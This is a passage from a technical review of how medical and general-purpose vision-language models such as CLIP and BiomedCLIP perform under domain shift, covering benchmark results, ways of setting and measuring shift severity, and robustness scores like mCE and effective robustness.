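| CLIP | 48.28% | 44.27% | 26.59% | 57.61% | 44.19% |
| MedCLIP | 47.78% | 40.55% | 25.45% | 45.66% | 39.86% |
| BiomedCLIP | 62.07% | 48.38% | 22.19% | 56.05% | 47.17% |
| GenMedCLIP | 60.24% | 55.83% | 37.85% | 56.61% | 52.63% |
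| MedP-CLIP | 68.47% | 59.35% | 33.12% | 56.47% | 54.35% |

CLIP averaged 44.19%, less than half a point above guessing. Seven of the eight medical models did better, but the best of them, at 54.35%, was still only 10.6 points above guessing. Without the guessing baseline, a reader might think that CLIP could diagnose nearly half of these patients.

CLIP's best result was on glaucoma, where it beat every medical model except UniMed-CLIP. Even there, it may have learned very little. Of the dataset's 705 images, 396 show the disease, so always answering "glaucoma" would score 56.2%. Five of the eight medical models scored within half a point of that.

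The same models perform very differently on other datasets. On Br35H, a set of 3,000 brain MRI images with and without tumors, Peng and colleagues found that CLIP scored 52.93% and BiomedCLIP scored 91.95%. MedP-CLIP, the best on average in the table above, scored only 58.61%. Its score rose to 79.37% when the user drew a box around the relevant region, which is useful in a clinic but gives the model part of the answer. Medical training can therefore close almost all of the gap or none of it, depending on the dataset, and the model that benefits most also changes.

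Larger comparisons often leave out general-purpose models. *Unifying Biomedical Vision-Language Expertise* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested zero-shot classification on 38 datasets covering nine types of medical image. Its model, MMKD-CLIP, was trained to imitate the embeddings of nine existing medical models and had the highest AUROC on seven of the nine image types. It was compared only with nine medical models, so the results can't show how far web-trained models fall or how much medical training helps.

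MMKD-CLIP, which had the best overall retrieval results of the ten models, ranked the right image first for only 0.68% of captions on part of MedTrinity-25M, a large and varied medical collection. On pictures and captions from ten medical textbooks, its recall at 1 was 8.45%. If medical models do this badly, we can't attribute all of a general-purpose model's low recall on ROCO to its training on web images.

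### Does medical training improve the image encoder?

Results on PatchCamelyon suggested that CLIP's image encoder captures more than its zero-shot scores reflect. In *Does Medical Specialization of VLMs Enhance Discriminative Power?*, Takeda and Sakai (2026) tested this on eight datasets, from brain MRI to skin lesions. They froze each image encoder and trained a linear classifier on its output, so the results didn't depend on the text encoder or the wording of the classes.

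Their study includes three pairs of general-purpose and medical models with the same type of image encoder. The averages below are over the eight datasets.

| General-purpose model | Accuracy | Medical model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 77.3% | BiomedCLIP | 78.0% |
| LLaVA | 79.0% | LLaVA-Med | 79.5% |
| SigLIP | 78.9% | MedSigLIP | 83.3% |

The first two medical models were less than a point ahead. MedSigLIP was 4.4 points ahead, but more than a third of that lead came from one dataset, on grading diabetic eye disease, where it scored 66% and SigLIP 53%. So with labelled examples, general-purpose encoders perform much closer to medical ones than CLIP's near-chance diagnoses suggest. In zero-shot use, CLIP seems mainly to lack the connection between the image and the medical term.

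The encoders may still not capture everything a doctor would see. Even with a trained classifier, CLIP was only 51% accurate on the eye disease dataset, which has five grades.

Takeda and Sakai conclude that improving the text encoder matters more than training on medical images. The results for LLM2CLIP, a general-purpose model that uses a large language model to encode text, support this. It averaged 81.0%, compared with 77.1% for CLIP with the same size of image encoder. But MedSigLIP scored higher than LLM2CLIP, and a better text encoder can't explain why DINOv2, which learned from images without any text, also beat CLIP with an average of 79.8%.

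They also suggest that training on figures from medical articles can make models worse, since many of those figures are charts or flow diagrams. In their plots of cervical cell images, models trained this way separated the types of microbe less clearly. The accuracies on the cervical dataset hardly differed, though: BiomedCLIP got 58% and the matching CLIP model 57%, while LLaVA-Med got 54% and LLaVA 56%.

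### Text printed on the images

Medical images often contain text. An ultrasound operator may label the body part, and a scanner may add measurements. CLIP can recognize printed text, so this text can affect its embeddings.

In a set of 780 breast ultrasound images, Takeda and Sakai found that the embeddings of images with the word "Breast" formed one cluster and those with "Axilla" (armpit) another. The models grouped images by these anatomical words more than by "Left" or "Right". Images with lines drawn around the tumor also formed a cluster.

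Researchers covered random parts of an image 4,096 times and recorded how a classifier's output changed, to see which parts it relied on. The words printed on the image affected the output a lot. This is a problem if a word happens to correlate with a diagnosis in the training data. For example, if most of the armpit images showed cancer, a classifier could do well by reading the printed label, but fail at a hospital that labels its images differently.

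Medical training doesn't seem to prevent this. The paper's main text reports no significant difference between medical and general-purpose models, although its abstract calls the general-purpose ones "particularly vulnerable". Takeda and Sakai didn't measure how many wrong diagnoses the words caused. Researchers could measure this directly by erasing or swapping the words and retesting the same classifier.

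### When CLIP beats medical models

A model trained on one kind of medical image may do no better than CLIP on another. Capsule endoscopy is a good test case. The patient swallows a pill containing a camera, which can take tens of thousands of pictures on its way through the gut. These pictures rarely come with written descriptions, so they are scarce in the image-text data used to train medical models.

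In *CapCLIP*, Wahab, Mehmood and Ugail (2026) tested how well several models could distinguish normal frames from abnormal ones without labelled examples. They averaged the results over five sets of descriptions. The scores are AUROC, so chance is 0.5.

| Model | KID2 | CrohnIPI | Galar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.618 | 0.709 | 0.583 |
| MedCLIP | 0.507 | 0.518 | 0.507 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.570 | 0.625 | 0.494 |
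| MedImageInsight | 0.612 | 0.781 | 0.600 |
| CapCLIP (best version) | 0.860 | 0.966 | 0.921 |

CLIP beat MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP on all three datasets. MedCLIP was close to chance, probably because it learned only from radiology. MedImageInsight, whose training data included endoscopy, beat CLIP on two datasets and was almost level on the third. When the models had to name the type of abnormality, BiomedCLIP beat CLIP on KID2, with a weighted F1 (an average over classes that counts common classes more) of 0.437 compared with 0.329, but CLIP was still ahead of it on the other two datasets.

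CapCLIP did far better than all the other models. Wahab and colleagues built it by continuing to train CLIP on about 24,000 capsule images, with captions that GPT-4o wrote from the images' labels. None of the images came from the three test datasets. BiomedCLIP did worse despite training on 15 million pairs, so the type of image seems to have mattered much more than the amount of medical data.

The comparison favors CapCLIP in one respect, because its captions came from class labels and its binary version trained on the same distinction between normal and abnormal that the test uses. The other models had to infer what "abnormal" looks like in the gut from the description alone.

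### Frontier generative models

We can't infer from CLIP's scores how well the large commercial models handle medical images. GPT, Claude and Gemini write answers instead of comparing embeddings, and many versions can reason at length before answering. Their developers also don't publish full lists of training data, so a test on X-rays can measure how well these models perform but not how much the X-rays differ from their training data.

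*ClinFusion* (2026) reports scores for three of these models on standard question sets. VQA-RAD covers radiology, SLAKE covers mainly radiology, and PathVQA covers pathology.

| Model | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | PathVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | 79.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.0 | 80.3 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.6 | 72.6 | 51.7 |

These scores measure more than diagnosis. Some questions ask which organ is visible or what kind of scan it is, and a model can sometimes guess an answer from the question's wording. All three models now have successors.

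Diagnosing whole cases is a harder test. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) includes 679 radiology cases. GPT-5's average diagnostic score on them was 16% higher at the medium reasoning setting than at the minimal one, and the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. GPT-5 scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro at the minimal setting but clearly above it at the medium one. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, got about a third of GPT-5's score at the medium setting.

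Since reasoning matters this much, the settings can decide which model scores highest in a comparison. In the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of a specialized radiology model compare it with general models. They switched reasoning off for GPT-5.4, set it to medium for Gemini 3 Flash, and limited Claude Opus 4.7 to 100 tokens of output. The settings for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 may make those models look weaker than they are.

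In pathology, results vary widely between models and between sources of cases. *CaseScope* (2026) measures how often a model names the exact diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 60.6% of cases from one source and 37.8% from another, compared with 39.9% and 25.2% for GPT-5.6-sol and 5.0% and 6.8% for the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Claude's 22.8-point drop between sources is larger than its lead over GPT-5.6-sol on either source.

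The best models also do worse than small specialized ones on some tasks. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, Lynch (2026) showed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 a close-up photograph and a dermatoscopic image of each of 200 skin lesions. There were six possible diagnoses. One model got 84 right and the other 85, or about 42%. Giving the same diagnosis for every lesion would have scored 25% if it was one of the two most common. Inception v3, an image classifier that Google published in 2015, got 125 right (62%) after Lynch, a dermatologist, fine-tuned it for about 20 minutes on public skin images.

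Doctors had biopsied all 200 lesions, including the harmless ones, so most had probably looked suspicious, and accuracy on ordinary moles would likely be higher. The older classifier also had labelled examples of the task, while the two frontier models had only their earlier training. Since skin photographs look much like ordinary web pictures, the frontier models' main difficulty was probably telling similar lesions apart.

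## How the severity of a shift is set and measured

The severity of a domain shift is how far the test images are from a model's training data. A low score on chest X-rays or skin lesions may come from a large shift or from a hard task, and researchers need to know the severity to tell these apart. Some set it themselves by damaging images in graded steps. Others rank datasets by their likeness to photographs, compute a distance between two sets of images, or test a model on images from a new hospital. These approaches keep different things fixed and can rank the same two shifts differently.

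### Graded corruptions

Most corruption tests copy the design of ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images. Each type has five levels of severity, so every image has 75 damaged versions. The scene and its label stay the same at every level.

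At the highest severity level, an image may no longer show the labeled object. *SwordBench* (2026), which used ImageNet-C to test methods for steering image representations, left out level 5 because the corruption often hid the object. A wrong answer on such an image is weak evidence about a model's robustness.

Snow and frost corruptions have no counterpart in radiology, so Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) chose the corruptions in *MedMNIST-C* separately for each of the 12 flat MedMNIST datasets. They added air bubbles and stain deposits to pathology slides, speckle noise to ultrasound, and black corners and printed characters to skin images. They also set the strengths separately for each dataset. Brightness, for example, might increase by a factor of 1.1 at level 1 and 1.9 at level 5. MediMeta-C, which is based on MediMeta, also uses graded corruptions.

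This tailoring makes the corruptions more realistic but the datasets harder to compare. The skin images have 15 corruptions and the OCT images have six, counting brighter and darker versions separately, so an average over all corruptions is a different test on each dataset.

MedMNIST-C uses the 224-pixel images, which is probably a good choice. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, reports that corruption results on 32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones. Results on the original 28-pixel MedMNIST images may also not carry over to larger images.

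A corruption level describes how a program altered the image, and the same alteration can lower one model's accuracy much more than another's. Di Salvo and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on the clean images and tested them on the corrupted ones. Balanced accuracy (the share of images classified correctly in each class, averaged across classes) fell from 75.4% to 56.2% for ResNet-50, but only from 78.9% to 72.0% for ViT-B/16, a newer type of network.

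Someone also has to decide which corruptions suit a given setting. DeepBench, which Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, introduced, gives this job to a language model. The procedure has four steps:

1. A researcher writes a description of the domain, such as how the images are made and what usually varies.
2. GPT-4o reads it and picks suitable corruptions and their settings from a fixed list.
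3. The researcher repeats the request 10 times and keeps the corruptions that win a majority vote.
4. A program applies them to the images and records how the tested model's answers change.

GPT-4o's choices were fairly stable across 10 requests and included brightness, contrast and rotation in most domains. But the requests used a temperature of zero, which makes a language model's output nearly repeatable, so their agreement is weak evidence. The agreement also doesn't show that these corruptions are the most common in hospitals. Service records or rejected scans would be better evidence for that.

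DeepBench can measure robustness without labels, using the label flip probability. This is the share of corrupted images for which the model's answer differs from its answer on the clean image. A change from a wrong answer to a right one also counts as a flip. A model that answers "chest X-ray" every time scores zero, which is the best possible score.

Koddenbrock and colleagues compared three models across six domains and found that CLIP was the most robust and ALIGN, an early Google model, the least. Their medical task was to name the type of image, such as a dental X-ray or a mammogram, not to make a diagnosis. A chest X-ray is still recognizable as one even if blur has erased a small nodule, so the same corruption can be mild for one task and severe for another.

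### Comparing levels across corruptions

In the five-level scheme, different corruptions at the same level, such as blur and noise at level 3, aren't necessarily equally damaging. Even two kinds of noise can differ. In the *SwordBench* tests of CLIP, Gaussian noise visibly lowered accuracy from level 3, while shot noise (the graininess of an image made with little light) did so only from level 4. The levels rank severity but have no fixed spacing, so level 4 isn't necessarily twice as severe as level 2.

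Some corruptions are harder than others, so for each type, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's errors over the five severity levels and divide by the errors of AlexNet, an older image classifier. This adjusts for the difficulty of a whole type, but it doesn't make level 3 of one type as hard as level 3 of another. It also measures difficulty only for AlexNet. ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet under changes in brightness and 89% as many under glass blur, so the two corruptions were not equivalent for ResNet-50 even after this adjustment.

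Another solution is to match the corruptions by how much they change the image. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, did this with structural similarity (SSIM), which compares small patches of the original and damaged images. For an original patch u and a damaged patch v,

SSIM(u, v) = (2μᵤμᵥ + C₁)(2σᵤᵥ + C₂) / [(μᵤ² + μᵥ² + C₁)(σᵤ² + σᵥ² + C₂)]

where μ is a patch's mean brightness, σ² its variance, σᵤᵥ the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1. Cui and colleagues defined level 1 as an SSIM of 0.90 to 0.98, level 3 as 0.70 to 0.79 and level 5 as 0.50 to 0.59. For each corruption, a program searches for a strength that lands in the right range, halving the search interval at each step.

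Two changes to an image can have the same SSIM but lose different amounts of information. Halving the contrast of a patch without changing its mean brightness reduces the variance to a quarter, and the covariance with the original is half the original variance. Ignoring the constants, SSIM is then 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Adding random noise with half the variance of the patch gives 2/(2 + 0.5), which is also 0.8, so both changes count as level 2. But stretching the grey values restores nearly all of the lost contrast, while no such simple operation removes the noise.

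Cui and colleagues' results fit this. When models answered questions about images, blur did the most harm, lowering accuracy by around 8 points. When models had to draw a box around a named structure, compression and Gaussian noise did the most harm, at about 33 points each. Differences between the models may explain some of that contrast, since only those drawing boxes had been fine-tuned for the task. Some corruptions never reached level 5, the most severe, at any setting, so that level may not cover the same corruptions as the milder ones.

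### Ranking datasets by their likeness to photographs

Corrupting photographs can't produce a shift as large as the one from photographs to X-rays. For larger shifts, researchers often use a ranking from Guo, Codella and colleagues (2019). *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* orders four datasets by whether their images show perspective, whether they show natural scenes or objects, and whether they are in color. Each dataset has one fewer of these properties than the one before it.

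They then took a small network trained on miniImageNet, a set of everyday photographs, and tested it on each dataset. Each test used five randomly drawn classes, with five labelled images per class to train a classifier and 15 to score it. The table gives average scores over 600 draws, where guessing would score 20%. The last column is for an untrained network with random weights. Both networks stayed frozen while the classifier was trained.

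| Images | Perspective | Natural content | Color | Trained on photographs | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop disease | Yes | Yes | Yes | 87.5% | 69.7% |
| Satellite | No | Yes | Yes | 75.7% | 58.0% |
| Skin lesions | No | No | Yes | 43.6% | 37.9% |
| Chest X-rays | No | No | No | 25.4% | 21.8% |

Accuracy falls in the order of the ranking, but it does so even for the random network, which had no training data and so no domain to shift away from. The datasets must therefore differ in difficulty for reasons other than their distance from photographs. This weakens Guo and colleagues' argument that the order confirms the benchmark works.

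The benefit of training on photographs is a better test of the ranking, because it measures how much of what the network learned was useful. With five labelled images per class, this training added about 18 points on crop disease and satellite images, 6 on skin lesions and 4 on chest X-rays, which fits the ranking quite well. With 50 images per class, it added as much on chest X-rays as on crop disease (10 points each), and it added 15 on satellite images and 6 on skin lesions.

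The method fixes the numbers of classes and labelled images, but not how similar the classes are to each other. It also works only because each dataset has all the photograph-like properties of the one below it. The three questions can't rank a greyscale street scene against a color image of skin, because Guo and colleagues don't say how much each property counts.

Researchers still use the ranking. *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026) repeats the order and the reasons for it. Scores from larger models follow the same order. *Florence* (2021), which describes a large vision model from Microsoft, reports 97.7% on crop disease, 90.0% on satellite images, 57.1% on skin lesions and 29.3% on chest X-rays, again with five labelled images per class.

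### Computing a distance between domains

A computed distance replaces these yes-or-no judgments with a number. The researcher runs images from both domains through the same encoder and compares the two sets of feature vectors. The Fréchet distance does this by treating each set as a normal distribution:

d² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean vectors, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, the formula reduces to

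d² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

If the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on photographs, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on X-rays, the squared distance is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. Nearly all of it comes from the difference in means.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) doesn't assume normal distributions. It uses a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two feature vectors are, and compares similarity within the domains with similarity between them:

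MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

In this formula, x and x′ are random images from one domain, y and y′ are random images from the other, and E is the average. If the domains are identical, the terms cancel to zero. A common kernel is exp(−(x − y)²/2h²), where the bandwidth h sets how close two values must be to count as similar. For the two distributions in the example above, MMD² is 0.85 with a bandwidth of 1 and 0.04 with a bandwidth of 10, so an MMD is hard to interpret without its kernel and bandwidth.

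Adler, Brandstetter and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning by Representation Fusion*, computed the Fréchet distance from miniImageNet to the four datasets in the ranking, using features from the Inception v3 classifier. Satellite images were closer to photographs (151.64) than crop disease images were (257.58), the reverse of the human ranking, but the rest of the order was the same. They suggest that satellite images may have more varied shapes and colors than pictures of leaves, and that the distance doesn't capture perspective.

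The choice of encoder can change the order as well. *Understanding Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Based on Domain Similarity and Few-Shot Difficulty* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used the earth mover's distance, the least effort needed to move one set of class averages onto the other, and converted it to a similarity, exp(−0.01 × distance), where higher means closer. The table shows the similarity to ImageNet for three of the nine encoders tried in the paper.

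| Encoder | Satellite | Crop disease | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.805 | 0.803 | 0.801 | 0.800 |
| ResNet18 | 0.829 | 0.823 | 0.828 | 0.815 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.444 | 0.386 | 0.409 | 0.390 |

Only the order within a row is meaningful, because each encoder has its own scale. With ResNet101, skin lesions and chest X-rays are almost equally far from photographs. With ResNet18, skin lesions are closer to photographs than crop disease is. With ViT-B/16, crop disease is further from photographs than chest X-rays are, although Oh and colleagues rank the two the other way round and write that chest X-rays are always the most dissimilar. On this evidence, satellite images are reliably the closest of the four, and the order of the other three is uncertain.

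Measuring a shift as a distance requires samples from both domains, but the training images of CLIP and most commercial vision-language models are not public. ImageNet can stand in for them, but it has no captions and probably far fewer medical images than the web does. A Fréchet distance between image features also does not measure shifts in labels or text.

A distance between two image domains, such as photographs and X-rays, is also different from a distance between images and their texts. Gambetti and colleagues used the second kind in their retrieval study, where CORAL compared X-rays with radiology reports. Neither kind depends on which report belongs to which image. Shuffling all the reports in a dataset would leave every Fréchet distance or MMD the same, but a model's success at finding the right report would drop to chance.

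### Changes of hospital and chains of processing

Researchers can avoid the question of whether a simulated shift is realistic by using a real change of source. They train a model on one institution's images and test it on another's, without using any labels from the second. Only the body part and type of scan are sure to stay the same, and the researchers don't choose how large the shift is.

Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, trained classifiers on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on CheXpert, a set from another institution. They compared versions of the same small network pretrained on either labelled ImageNet photographs or unlabelled chest X-rays. With the network frozen and only a linear classifier trained on the NIH labels, AUROC on CheXpert was 0.82 with ImageNet pretraining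 and 0.87 with chest X-ray pretraining. When part of the network was also trained, the scores were 0.85 and 0.88 respectively.

These figures suggest that X-rays prepare models better than photographs do. They don't show how severe the change of hospital was, because the comparison doesn't include the same models' scores on held-out NIH images. A score of 0.87 would be a large drop from 0.95 but almost no drop from 0.88. The results for each seed are also missing, and Bouaziz and colleagues don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

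A separate evaluation of image-text matching used different data. A model trained on PadChest, a set of X-rays with reports, was tested on matching images to their texts in another collection, OpenI. The version pretrained on ImageNet ranked the correct text first for 0.06% of OpenI images, with 6,800 candidates, and for 0.15% of PadChest images, with 15,000 candidates. If each entry served once as a query, that is about four correct matches on OpenI and 22 on PadChest, where guessing would be expected to get one on each.

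Matching got worse on the new source, but it was already so poor that it could not fall much further. Some matches counted as wrong may also have been acceptable, since several entries can have the same text. Labels cause similar problems in visual tests. Bouaziz and colleagues had to map the diseases named in the NIH data to those in CheXpert and decide how to treat findings that CheXpert marks as uncertain. Those decisions could account for part of any drop in the score.

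Even within one hospital, an image goes through several steps before it reaches a model. The scanner may light one side more than the other, the viewing software sets the brightness and contrast, and exporting the file may shrink or compress it. In *CoDA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated these three steps separately and in every combination, which gives seven variants. They limited the severity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), requiring a score of at least 0.9 or 0.8 over the whole image and again over the body part it shows. If an altered image scored too low, they blended it with the original until it met the limit.

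The limit fixes how different the image may look, but it doesn't ensure that the damage is typical. For each image, a program searched for the settings that pushed the model furthest from the correct answer. With the more effective of two search methods, BiomedCLIP's accuracy on chest X-rays fell from 64.0% to 45.5% under the stricter limit and to 24.5% under the looser one. With two classes, guessing would get about half right if they were equally common. Ordinary damage would not normally push a model as far below that as 24.5%, but the search could because it used the correct label of every image.

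Chen and colleagues conclude that chains of stages do more damage than single ones, but their detailed results are hard to reconcile with this. In one setting for BiomedCLIP on chest X-rays, export damage alone has a success rate of 100%, compared with 61% for all three stages together. These rates can't cover the same images, because the attack keeps the most harmful variant for each image. If export damage had fooled the model every time, overall accuracy would have been zero, but it was 32%. Without knowing which images each rate covers, we can't tell whether chains do more damage.

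### Severity and difficulty

Two datasets often differ in number of classes, label quality and image size as well as in domain. Any of these other differences can lower a score by itself, so a harder test does not necessarily involve a larger domain shift.

The number of classes alone can greatly affect accuracy. The formula for recall at 1 applies here too, with classes in place of captions. A model that ranks the right class above any given wrong one 90% of the time would be right 90% of the time with two classes, as in MedMNIST's breast ultrasound set, 53% with seven, as in the skin lesion set, and 2% with 38, as in the full crop disease set. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by always drawing five classes, but it remains in papers that report accuracy on whole datasets.

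Wrong test labels limit the score a model can reach. If a model is right about 90% of patients on a yes-or-no question, and 10% of the test labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. *SVasP* (2024) notes that the disease labels in the ranking's chest X-ray set come from text mining. A program extracted them from written reports, so they may be wrong where it processed a sentence incorrectly.

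Corruptions keep the labels fixed, but they can make a task harder by destroying evidence. A model may therefore do worse on corrupted images because information is missing or because the damage is unfamiliar. Training on corrupted images helps to separate these causes, since a model can get used to noise but can't recover lost detail. When Di Salvo and colleagues included their corruptions in training, a network's average AUROC on the corrupted test images rose from 84.1% to 93.3%. The gain was 4.0 points when the test used only categories of corruption left out of training. Much of the original loss was therefore probably due to unfamiliar damage rather than missing information.

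For whole datasets, Oh and colleagues estimated difficulty by removing most of the shift. They trained a network on a labelled fifth of each dataset and tested it on the rest, again with five classes and five labelled images per class. The table compares this network with one of the same type trained on ImageNet. The last column is the ImageNet network's margin over chance divided by the other network's margin.

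| Images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the same dataset | Difference | Share of the lead over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop disease | 92.8% | 99.5% | 6.7 points | 92% |
| Satellite | 84.7% | 96.7% | 12.0 points | 84% |
| Skin lesions | 44.1% | 55.6% | 11.5 points | 68% |
| Chest X-rays | 25.5% | 39.2% | 13.7 points | 29% |

The ImageNet network scored 59 points lower on chest X-rays than on satellite images, but not having trained on the right images lowered its score by almost the same amount in both cases, 13.7 and 12.0 points. Measured in points, the two shifts look about equally severe, and the rest of the 59-point gap comes from task difficulty. The last column, however, shows that the ImageNet network achieved most of what was possible on satellite images but less than a third on chest X-rays, which agrees with the original ranking.

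Neither calculation is clearly the right one. A gap in points tends to look small when even the best score is low, while a share becomes unstable as that score approaches chance. The comparison also reflects more than the shift, since the second network had already seen labelled examples of the test classes. But even that network got 61% of the chest X-rays wrong, compared with 74% for the one trained on ImageNet, so about four fifths of the errors would remain without the shift.

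## Robustness scores and the problem of models near chance level

After testing a model on clean and shifted images, researchers still have to turn the results into a robustness score. Let a₁ be the model's accuracy on ordinary test images and a₂ its accuracy under the shift. The common scores are:

- Accuracy under shift: a₂ itself.
- Absolute drop: a₁ − a₂.
- Share of accuracy retained: a₂ / a₁.
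- Mean corruption error (mCE): for each type of corruption c, divide the model's errors by those of a baseline model, Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_base(s, c), where E is the share of wrong answers and s runs over the severity levels. The mCE is the average over all types, times 100.
- Relative mCE: the same formula, but with each error replaced by its increase over that model's error on clean images.
- Effective robustness: a₂ − β(a₁), where β(a₁) is the shifted accuracy that a₁ would predict.

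Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced effective robustness because models with higher ordinary accuracy usually do better under a shift too. To find β, they plotted a₂ against a₁ for 78 standard ImageNet classifiers and fitted a straight line on a logit scale:

logit(β(a₁)) = m · logit(a₁) + k, with logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

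Here m and k are the slope and intercept of the line. A model above the line has positive effective robustness.

These scores can rank two models in opposite orders. In an invented example, model A falls from 60% to 50% and model B from 90% to 78%. The baseline falls from 55% to 40%. The line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5, so it predicts 47.6% for A and 84.5% for B.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Better |
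|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under shift | 50% | 78% | B |
| Absolute drop | 10 points | 12 points | A |
| Share retained | 83% | 87% | B |
| mCE | 83 | 37 | B |
| Relative mCE | 67 | 80 | A |
| Effective robustness | +2.4 points | −6.5 points | A |

Score names can also be misleading. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), a study of pathology images, defines "relative corruption error" as the error on corrupted images divided by the error on clean ones. This ratio needs no baseline model, and it is 1.25 for model A and 2.2 for model B.

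Effective robustness is a well-established measure for photographs. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that CLIP has high effective robustness, and that training on a random part of the same data lowers accuracy but not effective robustness. The measure is harder to use on medical images, because fitting the line takes many comparable models. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) notes that the usual method also relies on a single ordinary test set. No single set resembles the training data of both CLIP and BiomedCLIP.

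The linear fit can also fail near chance. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 classifier got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 all scored near chance on it, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger models, so they had to use a piecewise linear fit.

### MediMeta-C and RobustMedCLIP

Imam and colleagues used mCE to measure how robust medical models are to corrupted images. To build their benchmark, MediMeta-C, they took the test images of five MediMeta datasets and applied seven corruptions: Gaussian noise, impulse noise, motion blur, zoom blur, and changes in brightness, contrast and pixelation. Each corruption has five severity levels, which gives 175 corrupted test sets. They also tested the models on five similar datasets from MedMNIST-C. The baseline is the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, so that model's mCE is always 100, whatever its accuracy.

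The study compared CLIP with MedCLIP, BiomedCLIP, UniMed-CLIP and its own model, RobustMedCLIP. The main version of RobustMedCLIP starts from BiomedCLIP and adds low-rank updates to the image encoder's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image. These updates make up about 1% of 87 million parameters. Training uses only clean images and raises the similarity between each image and the description of its correct class. The main results are for a model tuned on 10% of the training images. For blood cells, that is about 1,200 images, or 150 per class on average.

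RobustMedCLIP had the lowest mCE on seven of the ten datasets. The comparison favors it, though, because it was trained on labelled images from the same datasets, while the other models mostly relied on class descriptions. Imam and colleagues hypothesize that a few images from many kinds of scan help more than a large number from one kind, but their experiments don't test this because they varied only the number of images.

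The table shows accuracies on MediMeta-C, with the corrupted figures averaged over all corruptions and levels. Chance level is the share of the most common class, except for OCT, where it is 25% because the calculation assumes four equally common classes. The last column shows the mCE of a program that ignores the image and always gives the same answer.

| Images | Classes | Chance level | CLIP, clean → corrupted | RobustMedCLIP, clean → corrupted | RobustMedCLIP's mCE | mCE of a constant answer |
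|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 8 | 19.5% | 17.8% → 18.4% | 80.1% → 42.7% | 70.1 | 98.7 |
| Breast calcifications | 2 | 60.4% | 41.1% → 42.2% | 60.7% → 60.6% | 68.2 | 68.6 |
| Chest X-rays | 3 | 38.8% | 37.5% → 37.0% | 60.9% → 50.8% | 78.0 | 97.2 |
| Retinal photographs | 2 | 79.1% | 78.3% → 78.8% | 79.4% → 71.6% | 134.1 | 98.7 |
| Retinal OCT | 4 | 25.0% | 24.3% → 24.9% | 67.7% → 48.2% | 69.0 | 99.9 |

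CLIP's accuracy on clean images was below chance level on all five datasets. RobustMedCLIP was clearly above it on three.

### Blood cells

CLIP classified 17.81% of the clean blood cell images correctly and 18.42% of the corrupted ones. Corruption didn't reduce its accuracy because it was already near chance. According to *A dataset of microscopic peripheral blood cell images*, 19.48% of the cells in the source collection are neutrophils, so always answering "neutrophil" would probably have been more accurate than CLIP on both versions.

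RobustMedCLIP's accuracy fell by almost half on corrupted images, from 80.05% to 42.73%. Its mCE of 70.1 is still much better than CLIP's 100, because mCE only compares the models' errors on corrupted images and does not account for their accuracy on clean ones. The average also hides large differences between corruptions. RobustMedCLIP was 67.60% accurate under brightness changes but only 19.06% accurate under impulse noise, no better than answering "neutrophil" every time.

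A baseline near chance level also largely prevents mCE from adjusting for some corruptions being harder than others. CLIP misclassified between 79.9% and 82.8% of the blood cells under every corruption, so dividing by its errors is almost the same as dividing by a constant. RobustMedCLIP's average error (57.27%) divided by CLIP's (81.58%) gives 70.2%, nearly identical to the published mCE.

Relative mCE would be meaningless with CLIP as the baseline, because CLIP's score barely changes under these types of noise. Under Gaussian noise, RobustMedCLIP lost 47.75 points and CLIP lost 0.23, a ratio of about 208. Under impulse noise, CLIP gained 0.15 points, so the ratio would be about −407.

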